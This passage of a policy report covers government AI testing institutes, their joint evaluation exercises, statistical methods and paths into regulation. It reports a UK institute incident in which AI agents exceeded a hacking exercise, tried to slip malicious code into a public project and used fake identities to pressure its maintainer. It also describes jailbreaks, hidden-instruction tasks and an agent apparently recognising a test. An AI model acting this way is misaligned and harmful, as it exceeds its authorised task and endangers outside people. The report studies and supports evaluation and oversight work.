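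A government can also redirect an institute by changing its managers, which may matter more than changing its name. The US institute got a new director in April 2026 and lost him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also been acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. According to two former officials cited by ABC News, by November the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office.

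Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen. The institute played little part in the decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6, so it might well gain influence from the move, but it might also lose some of the independence that makes its findings credible.

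ABC News also reports that the institute has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on certain systems had stopped appearing. The first claim is too broad, because the institute has continued to publish methods and at least some results on Chinese models. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August, as well as guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance at a task. The guidance and the draft use the institute's newest name, so they date from the autumn. The claim is more plausible for results on American models.

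### A British test that reached real websites

In July 2026 the British institute, AISI, caused a security incident. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are practice networks for hacking exercises, by having seven models attempt a challenge on them. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

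In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

The institute had switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents internet access to download tools, so the agents had not broken out of a sealed environment. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed.

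The runs had no dedicated monitoring. The activity began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

The institute conceded that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. Given its own measurements, it should have done so sooner. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows eightfold in 15 months, so a precaution that suited one generation of agents can be badly out of date by the next year.

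The institute announced several changes:

- Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and the cyber ranges will get detailed controls on what agents can reach.
- New monitoring will watch evaluations as they run and be able to block actions outside the task.
- Designers will assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and will check that the intended solution works.
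- Staff will search past evaluations for similar behaviour that they missed.

The institute also said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently. It deserves credit for disclosing all this within about ten days. But it investigated itself first and chose its own reviewer, and a less candid institute could have said nothing. Privileged access creates risks that ordinary use doesn't, since the testers were running models without the filters that protect the public. Wählisch reasonably concludes that institutes' security should face the same scrutiny they apply to companies.

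### What Germany has still to decide

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute (DE-AISI). Public interest grew during a debate about whether criminals could use Claude Mythos to attack the country's banks. The institute is to analyse advanced models and work with other countries towards common standards. In September, Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were competing to host it.

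Its mandate was also still disputed. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants a research body with no regulatory role that studies threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence favour a broader remit that includes privacy, human oversight and the use of AI in workplaces, healthcare and policing. Bitkom's version would resemble the British institute after its renaming. The broader remit would cover more of the OECD's principles, but the same number of staff would have less time for each frontier model.

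Germany could avoid some of the weaknesses of the older institutes without making the new one a regulator. Wählisch recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings, and asks which authority could demand corrective action once the institute finds a serious threat. The candidates include Germany's cybersecurity office, its network regulator and the EU AI Office. For a dangerous general-purpose model, the EU AI Office is the most obvious choice because it already has the power to order changes. The German government would still have to decide when the institute's researchers must pass on a finding, and whether a promise of confidentiality to the developer could prevent this.

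## How the network of institutes agrees on testing methods

A government can make little use of another's test result unless it knows how the testers got it. The Network's ten members have worked on this problem since 2024. They began by testing the same models together to see where their results differed, and in 2026 they started to publish the practices they agree on.

### How the Network is run

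The Network grew out of a non-binding text, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which leaders of ten countries and the EU issued at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. They wanted to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety" (quoted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, by the think tank CSIS, 2024). In September the US government announced that Kenya, which had not signed the statement, would be the last of the initial members.

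The institutes launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations". The institutes presented joint tests in Paris in February 2025 and in Vancouver that July, and met again in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026. The last two meetings were held alongside large AI research conferences, and company representatives attended both.

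The Network has no treaty, and its 2026 publications report agreement without mentioning a vote. Members seem to reach agreement in stages. A few institutes run a joint test, and others translate, grade or check the results. Members then discuss what they learned with researchers and companies, publish the points they agree on, and list the rest as open questions. In San Diego, for instance, participants thought templates for test reports could be useful but couldn't agree on how flexible to make them, so they listed that question as open.

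Readers of the Network's documents can see at least some of its members' disagreements. An OECD Recommendation, by contrast, doesn't list the points its members failed to settle, so readers have to guess at them from vague wording.

Britain has coordinated the Network since December 2025 and leads the drafting of its guidance. Writing the first draft usually gives a country some influence over the result. The United States has influence too, since its institute hosted the San Diego meeting and the guidance builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2.

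### Why the name changed

Members confirmed in San Diego that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

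Others paid more attention to the removal of "safety" from the network's name. The regulatory news service MLex headlined its story *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reported that the mandate had changed as well as the name in *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

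Members describe the Network's purpose differently. Britain's AI minister spoke of building trust in AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American institute takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Governments with such different aims can still agree on how to calculate a margin of error, which may be one reason the Network's name includes the word "measurement".

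How much the renaming changed the work is hard to judge. The Network's first joint test, in 2024, was already more about method than safety. Its next two covered harmful requests, fraud and hacking. The first guidance under the new name mostly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of their safeguards. That supports the critics, but measuring what a model can do is also part of safety work, and the guidance lists possible misuse for cyberattacks as one reason to test. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier in 2025, so the Network was probably following its two most prominent members.

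### When two scores differ

Suppose two institutes each ask the same model 100 questions. One reports 70% correct and the other 62%. Before looking for a reason, they should check whether the 8-point gap could be due to chance.

If each institute drew its own random sample of questions, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.067,

or about 6.7 points. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if the institutes repeated the whole exercise with new questions. A gap of 8 points is only 1.2 standard errors. Even if the two set-ups were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear a little under a quarter of the time.

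With 1,000 questions each, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points. The same gap is then almost four standard errors, and one that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Ten times as many questions reduce the standard error only by a factor of about three, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

Two institutes can compare their results more reliably by using the same questions, since neither then gets an easier set by luck. Only the questions on which their results differ affect the gap. Suppose the model got ten questions right only at the first institute and two right only at the second, with the same result at both on the other 88. The gap is still 8 points, but its standard error is now about 3.4, so chance is a much less likely explanation. If the results had differed on 38 questions, 23 one way and 15 the other,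 the standard error would be about 6.1 and chance could easily explain the gap.

Asking a model more questions can show that a gap between two institutes' scores is real, but not what caused it. The model may have scored higher at one institute because of how staff worded the prompt (the text given to the model), which language they used, or who marked the answers. The Network's joint exercises produced examples of all three.

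| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented | San Francisco, November 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Vancouver, July 2025 |
| Led by | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore and UK |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts; more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
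| What went wrong | Institutes' software read answers differently | Literal translations; AI graders missed harmful answers | Faulty tools and test environments |

All the named models are now old, and their scores say little about current ones. The lessons about method have lasted better.

### The first exercise: software and prompts

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with rules for scoring the answers. The benchmarks were probably too easy to tell strong models apart, but the institutes wanted to practise working together, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains.

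On a benchmark of school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore still got 89.9%, while the Americans, using the same eight examples, got 96.4%. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two choices: how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how long that text could be, since a model that reasons correctly but reaches the limit before answering gets no marks. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

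The second benchmark tested reading comprehension and included questions that the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would make something up. Here the institutes deliberately used different prompts:

- Britain gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3.
- Singapore gave basic instructions and four examples, and it scored 77.5.
- The United States had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. It scored 82.7.

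The British and American results came with margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points. Even if those margins are single standard errors, the gap of 9.4 points is almost 19 times its own standard error, too large to be chance. It arose from different methods rather than a mistake. Britain measured what the model did with little help, while the United States came closer to measuring the best it could do. A government that wants to know how a chatbot will serve ordinary users may prefer the British figure, but one that worries about a skilled criminal should prefer the American figure.

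Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But for every language, the institute gave the model worked examples of reasoning in English, which may have widened the gap.

### The second exercise: languages and graders

For the second exercise, members translated prompts into nine languages besides English, including Japanese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions). An AI grader marked each answer as acceptable or not, and then people who knew the language marked the answer again. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

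Human evaluators rated an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored somewhat below English. Jailbreaking was the largest problem. In the Japanese institute's tests, one kind of attack succeeded against one model 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese. Against the other model, it succeeded 23% of the time in English and 33% in Japanese.

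Weaker safeguards are the obvious explanation for such gaps, but translation can also change the question. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a word that only means "copy". The right answer can also depend on a country's law. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant as a request to break copyright, but the Canadian institute pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Models also sometimes answered in a different language from the prompt, and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

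The choice of grader mattered about as much. In six of the ten languages, the AI grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers, and in Japanese on 18.9%. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the grader had detected only the warning. In a French example, a model that was supposed to keep a password secret refused to reveal it, but added that it was not "Delta012", which was the actual password. The AI grader recorded this as a success.

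In the Japanese institute's figures for one model, the AI grader marked 41 of 400 answers as unacceptable, while the human graders marked 81 of the same answers. The model therefore scored about 90% with the AI grader and 80% with the human graders. Testing it on 4,000 prompts would not have closed that gap, because the errors all went in one direction. The human graders rejected all 41 answers that the AI grader rejected, and 40 more.

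Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. The Japanese graders could see which model had written an answer and how the AI had marked it, and their institute recommended hiding both in future. In South Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they marked the same answer again.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, in which Britain ran the tests and other members helped with translation and analysis. This time the institutes agreed on the prompts before they began. The Network reports in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) that this made the review faster than in the first exercise.

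### The third exercise: agents

By July 2025 the members had moved on to testing agents. The results of this third joint exercise were published at the time of the Network's meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in full.

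Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave agents simulated tools, such as an email program that sent nothing, and three kinds of task:

- Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. A safe agent should refuse.
- In others, the user asked for something innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send away the user's money or data. A safe agent should do the task and ignore the instruction.
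- The rest were innocent but risky. For instance, the user asked the agent to post several tweets from a file, and one of them contained a password. A safe agent should leave it out or ask first.

The better agent passed an average of 46% of the tasks across nine languages, and the weaker one passed 23%. These numbers are hard to interpret because an agent can pass a task through incompetence. The Canadian institute found that the weaker agent resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. Its testers thought this was because the agent was worse at following Farsi instructions, since its tools also failed more often in that language. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as the models became more capable in it.

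Grading was also harder. Two AI graders disagreed with people on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. When an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people usually counted that as a failure, but an AI grader might pass it because the agent hadn't finished. The testers had learned from the previous round to keep the AI grades off the human graders' main worksheet.

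The simulation also caused problems. One agent agreed to create a false identity, then warned that people should use such simulations responsibly. It had apparently detected that the situation wasn't real, so it might have behaved differently outside a test.

Britain led the cybersecurity part, in which three institutes ran two models on 119 hacking puzzles. They changed one setting at a time to see what affected the score. The choice of benchmark mattered most, and small changes to the prompt or the available tools had no clear effect. Letting each model process 5 million tokens (small chunks of text) instead of 2.5 million barely helped. Running each puzzle five times reduced the uncertainty, but another five runs added little.

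Some puzzles were faulty. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions named the file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four failures in ten attempts. A more skilled model could have worked around many of these faults, but the scores probably understated what the two models could do.

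The report contains a mistake that shows why readers need the underlying data. Its detailed results show that Model E got worse when the testers raised the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, while Model F barely changed. The summary of key findings states the reverse, so someone who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

The American institute led the first exercise with two others. It isn't among the participants in the third, though the testers used software it had written. Its influence on the Network since then seems to have come more through written guidance than through joint testing.

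Smaller groups of members have continued the work. In January 2026, South Korea and Singapore finished a joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, when nobody is trying to trick them. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the test and traces the idea for it to the third exercise, where agents had trouble handling such data even in harmless tasks.

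### What members agreed in February 2026

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement from the San Diego meeting. NIST calls the consensus "preliminary".

1. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it.
2. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
3. They should choose settings that fit the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary performance.
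4. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
5. They should report each evaluation separately.
6. They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
7. They should state how uncertain the results are and make tests resemble real use.
8. They should consider different languages and cultures.

Some of these are hard to disagree with, such as having a reason to run a test. Others are specific enough to check, such as giving a margin of error. Singapore's scores in the first exercise did not include one.

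The Network's own work doesn't fully meet the second point. The report on the second exercise names its two models but doesn't match them to their scores, and the report on the third doesn't name its models at all. Outsiders can't repeat a test without knowing what the institutes tested. The institutes left out these details because they were studying methods and didn't want to publish a ranking, but a company could make the same excuse.

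Five questions remained open:

- Should every evaluation rest on a "risk model", meaning an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators do first when they lack time and money?
- What should they keep secret, so that they don't help people misuse a model?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test a whole AI system, such as a customer service agent with its tools and safeguards, and not just the model inside it?

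The agreed points mostly describe good scientific habits, while the open questions involve harder choices about money, secrecy and what counts as a risk. For example, the third exercise's lessons about faulty puzzles are harmless to publish, but a full record of a successful biological weapons test wouldn't be.

Individual institutes have since published papers proposing answers to three of the five questions, according to AISI. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except for dangerous details such as data on chemical weapons. France's recommends starting from the decision that a test will inform and running a cheap test first to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. Singapore's explains how to test whole systems in realistic conditions. Each paper carries only one institute's name, so it doesn't show that the other nine agree.

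### The July 2026 guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for the Seoul meeting. It is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they didn't develop) that use an existing benchmark. It covers tests that software scores, often with another AI model as the grader.

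Most of the paper's advice is about specific things evaluators should do. That makes it closer to a norm than the OECD's clause on override mechanisms, which doesn't specify who should act. But the paper doesn't commit the ten institutes to following the advice in their own tests.

The evaluator first sets the objectives by writing down why they are running the test, then defining exactly what it should measure. "Can this model answer graduate-level science questions?" is specific enough to test, whereas "Is this model good at science?" is too vague. The specific question also limits what the evaluator can claim afterwards, because a high score wouldn't show that the model can run a laboratory.

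A test has **construct validity** if it measures what its users think it measures. The Farsi test fell short of this because its safety score also rose when an agent lacked the skill to do harm. The guidance advises evaluators to measure components such as safety and skill separately, to read individual questions where possible, and to explain why the tasks are relevant to real use. It also warns that automatic marking can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score, even if something else matters more.

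The guidance separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator marks them. When evaluators compare models, they should always mark the answers in the same way. Whether they should also hold prompts and settings constant depends on the purpose. They should do so to compare models under the same conditions, but if they want to find out the most that each model can do, a prompt that suits one model may be unfair to another.

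Two institutes could therefore both follow the guidance and still get different results, such as the first exercise's 73.3 and 82.7. But each would have recorded its purpose and prompts, so a reader could see why the numbers differ without the teams having to meet weekly.

Evaluators try different instructions and settings to bring out a model's full ability, a practice called elicitation. But if they try 50 prompts and report the best score, some of that score is luck on those particular questions. The guidance therefore recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts with no overlap: a handful of questions for first experiments, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

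Tuning on some questions and scoring on the rest guards against overfitting but makes the score less precise. With a benchmark of 100 questions, the final score might rest on only 25. A score of 70% would then have a standard error of about 9 points. If two institutes each used a different 25, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 13 points. Asking each question several times reduces the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't add new questions. A footnote in the guidance describes the percentages as only a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. With small benchmarks, evaluators may have to choose between tuning less and accepting a very uncertain result.

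Before relying on an AI grader, evaluators should compare its marks with human ones on a representative sample. In the Japanese case above, even 100 answers marked by both would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. Evaluators can also measure how often several AI graders agree, though this won't reveal mistakes that all the graders make.

**Logging.** Evaluators should keep the full record of a test, not just the average score. This includes:

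- what the model received and what it answered
- how the grader marked each answer
- the model's version and the company that hosted it
- the settings, the prompt templates and the exact version of the test code
- whether a run was a trial, part of the tuning or the final test.

The hosting company matters because two companies can run the same model differently, for example in a compressed form that costs less and performs worse. An evaluator could then blame the model for a fault in the service. Records also help evaluators catch cheating, such as a model finding the answers online, and look for signs that the model recognized it was being tested, although it may have done so without mentioning it.

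After the first exercise in 2024, the institutes discussed registering their plans before a test, so that nobody could change the method after seeing the results. The 2026 guidance calls this best practice, but only in its glossary, and its step-by-step instructions don't include it.

### What the guidance leaves out

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* excludes most of the tests that matter for judging whether a frontier model is dangerous.

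| Outside the guidance | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming and other tests of safeguards | Can someone get past the model's protections? |
| Tests of agents | What can the model do with tools over a long task? |
| Tests of propensities | Does the model tend to cheat or deceive? |
| Human uplift studies | Does the model help people do something better than a web search would? |
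| Expert assessment | Can the model do specialised work at a professional level? |
| Interpretation of results | What does the score mean? |

Two of the Network's three joint exercises dealt largely with subjects on this list. The second tested safeguards and the third tested agents. Members had practical experience of both, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole reason for leaving them out.

The gaps don't prove that members disagree. The Network chose automated tests partly because new evaluators are likely to start with them, and it may cover other kinds later. Much of the basic advice still applies to agents, and the guidance refers readers to other publications for the rest. The third exercise also showed that methods for testing agents were unsettled, so guidance issued too early could have spread bad practices.

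Better science alone won't settle how to interpret test results, because governments can agree on a result and still disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose two institutes follow every step of the testing method and agree that a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks. One government may think this justifies delaying the model's release, while another may see a useful tool for finding weaknesses in its own networks. A text that ten governments accept is easier to write if it covers measurement but not interpretation.

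Members plan to work on agents next. The July guidance advises evaluators to turn off internet access where it isn't essential, so that models can't look up the answers. After the British institute's incident later that month, guidance on agents will also need to cover the danger to people outside the test.

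## How the institutes' methods reach national policy

The Network's July guidance is not binding, even on the ten institutes that agreed on it. Its methods can still reach national policy if a government agency, a regulator, a standards committee or a minister adopts them. For example, the guidance advises keeping 20–30% of a benchmark's questions unseen until the final run. This method became *available* when the Network published it. It would be *cited* if a regulator mentioned it as an example of good testing, and *required* only if a law or contract obliged a developer to use it. Most of what the institutes publish about testing is available but has gone no further. Governments cite some of it and so far require very little.

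### How an American draft became shared guidance

On 30 January 2026 the US institute published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for tests that software can score. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft reflects the institute's experience evaluating frontier models with American companies, and research at NIST and elsewhere. The Network calls the draft the most notable of the documents its own guidance builds on.

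| | NIST AI 800-2, January 2026 draft | Network guidance, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Developers, companies that deploy AI, third-party evaluators | Third-party evaluators |
| Subject | Language models and agents | Language models, with agents mostly left to other documents |
| Opening part | Defining objectives and selecting benchmarks | Defining objectives and selecting evaluations |
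| Middle part | Implementing and running evaluations | Implementing and running evaluations |
| Final part | Analysing and reporting results | None |
| Term for drawing out a model's full ability | Performance optimisation | Capability elicitation |

The Network kept the structure of two of the American draft's three parts almost unchanged. It also drew on the draft for its three principles for designing a test: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. But the other members narrowed the readership, changed some of the vocabulary and pointed evaluators to British and Singaporean testing software. They also left out the part on analysing and reporting results, perhaps partly because members had failed to agree in San Diego on how flexible report templates should be.

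An institute seems most likely to spread its methods if it has a full draft ready when the group needs one. That favours institutes with spare staff, or with a parent like NIST that has written technical guidance for decades. Kenya's institute, which has no reported budget of its own, is badly placed to produce such drafts.

The evidence for American influence is good but not conclusive. NIST said in February that the members' consensus reflected many of the US institute's "ongoing efforts", but NIST has an interest in saying so. The institute released its draft after the San Diego meeting, so the draft may already have reflected other members' influence. Any competent group would also have included some of the same advice, such as deciding what a test is for before running it.

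Comments on the draft closed on 31 March. The Network's guidance still linked to the draft in July, so ten governments' shared advice relied on a text that NIST could still change. One response, the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), came from Princeton researchers who study the reliability of AI agents. The Network's guidance recommends a paper on the same subject, probably theirs, so academics can influence the guidance both through an American consultation and directly.

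NIST AI 800-2 is therefore available and cited, but its publication does not oblige anyone to follow it. A government could require its own suppliers to do so. For example, a health ministry could include a contract clause requiring a chatbot's developer to test the chatbot according to the NIST practices. The clause would bind only that developer. NIST mentions procurement as one use for evaluation reports but does not propose such a clause.

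NIST published the next American draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. The Network's July guidance does not cover studies of uplift, meaning how much AI helps people, and refers readers to the research organisation RAND instead. If members decide to cover uplift next, they will again have an American text to start from.

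### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest requirement to evaluate frontier models. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act doesn't identify those protocols.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies some of the detail on the EU AI Act's duty to evaluate models. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, still have to evaluate their models and show compliance in another adequate way.

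As the Network notes in a footnote to its guidance, the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate three qualities. The Network's own joint exercises show how a test can fall short on each:

- **Internal validity** means that the result reflects what the model can do and not a fault in the test. A hacking puzzle that gave the model the wrong file name lacked it.
- **External validity** means that the result also holds outside the test. An agent that notices it is in a simulation may behave differently with real customers.
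- **Reproducibility** means that another team using the same method would get a similar result. Nobody can attempt this with the third exercise, because the report doesn't name the models.

The Network's guidance would help a developer with all of these. Checking individual questions improves internal validity, realistic prompts improve external validity, and full records let somebody else repeat the test. But a developer could follow all the guidance and still fall short of the Code, which also covers tests of safeguards. In most cases the Code also expects signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators, while the guidance covers only how such evaluators should run one kind of test.

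The guidance cites the Code, which is a year older and so could not have cited the guidance. EU law requires certain qualities in a test, and the Network offers one way of achieving them. A developer could use the guidance as evidence that its methods reflect the state of the art, and the European Commission could use it to argue that another developer's methods don't, but neither would have to accept the other's argument.

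The EU AI Office, a member of the Network, organised the drafting of the Code. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text, with comments from around a thousand participants. It is unclear whether the British institute or any other supplied some of the wording. The vocabulary doesn't help to settle this, because researchers in psychology and medicine were using terms such as "external validity" long before AI institutes existed. Unlike the OECD's definition of an AI system, these terms are not distinctive enough to trace from one text to another.

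### What American states and Congress ask for

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards and to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

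The California law requires a developer to describe its approach, but it doesn't require any particular test or an outside audit, and it gives the US institute no role in approving a model. But a developer has to comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework says the developer will follow NIST AI 800-2, which is voluntary federal advice, California can enforce that commitment. Because the developer decides which methods become binding on it, a cautious lawyer will advise it to name as few as possible.

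Much therefore depends on how specific California expects these descriptions to be. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. This is plausible because most leading developers are based in California and would rather write one framework than several.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks. Illinois's law goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

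A developer can be required to hire an auditor without being required to use an institute's methods. If the developer promises in its framework to "test for cyber risks before release", an auditor could confirm that it ran a test without checking whether the questions were too easy or whether anyone had tried to draw out the model's full ability. A promise to follow named testing practices would give the auditor much more to check.

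*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. The regulator would need test methods quickly, and the US institute, which is in the same department, would be an obvious source. As of early December 2026, all three bills were still proposals, and one was only a discussion draft.

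### The slow route through standards bodies

Formal standards come from organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a committee on AI. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI and America's ANSI. AI institutes have no vote, but their staff can join a national delegation as experts or persuade the national body to propose a new standard.

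A proposal then goes through several drafts. Experts write the early ones, national bodies comment and vote, and the experts revise the text to deal with objections. ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication.

The British institute found that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every five months. If that continued for the three years a committee spends on a standard, the tasks would become about 150 times longer (2^(36/5)). A standard that prescribed particular hacking puzzles would be useless by the time it appeared, but one for keeping records or checking an AI grader against people would stay useful much longer. The Network has agreed on practices of this second kind.

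NIST has tried to shorten the process by writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it develops with public comment and offers to standards bodies. In July 2025 it published an outline for a zero draft on testing and evaluating AI. This is the clearest case of an institute's parent organisation preparing evaluation methods for formal standardisation. But an outline is only an early step towards a standard, and the committee that receives a zero draft can rewrite or reject it.

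Governments have good reason to refer to standards in law, because legislators can then require a product to be "accurate" and leave engineers to work out how to measure it. Under the EU's formal procedure, the European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard, assesses the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that its method is good enough. Most companies prefer the standard, so a voluntary standard becomes close to compulsory in practice.

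Late standards can delay the law. The European Commission wanted the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but the European standards bodies missed that date. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because companies did not yet have standards to follow.

Those standards concern AI used in areas such as hiring and machinery, not the frontier models that institutes test. For frontier models, the AI Act lets developers rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard replaces it. Committee work on such a standard would be the best opportunity to make the Network's methods routine practice at companies. France, an EU member, could send its institute's experts. The British and American institutes would have less direct access, although European committees often adopt ISO and IEC texts.

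World trade rules also add some pressure. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments that regulate products should generally base their rules on relevant international standards. A testing standard from ISO could therefore influence countries outside the Network, at least for physical products that contain AI. It is less certain how far the agreement covers models that companies offer over the internet.

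### Scientific evidence for ministers

Institutes can also influence policy by giving ministers evidence. The most ambitious attempt is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and the British institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than a hundred experts prepared the second, with support from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to the OECD blog post *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026).

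The report reviews existing research and makes no policy recommendations. According to Tiedrich's summary, it finds that evaluations often fail to predict how AI will perform in the real world, because scores are inflated or test conditions differ from real ones. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may choose a measure that turns out to be useless or harmful, while one that waits for better evidence may act too late.

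Better evaluations would make this dilemma easier to manage, which is a good argument for funding institutes. The British institute therefore helps to produce a report whose findings support more of its own kind of work. This makes the institute and the report less independent of each other than they look, but it isn't a reason to distrust the findings, since the secretariat doesn't decide what the scientists conclude.

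The best-documented link between the international report and a law is in California. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom, drew on the first edition of the international report. The legislature then referred to the group's work in the findings at the start of SB 53. This link is indirect, and it doesn't show that the law would have been different without the international report. California had already debated a stricter bill in 2024, which Newsom vetoed.

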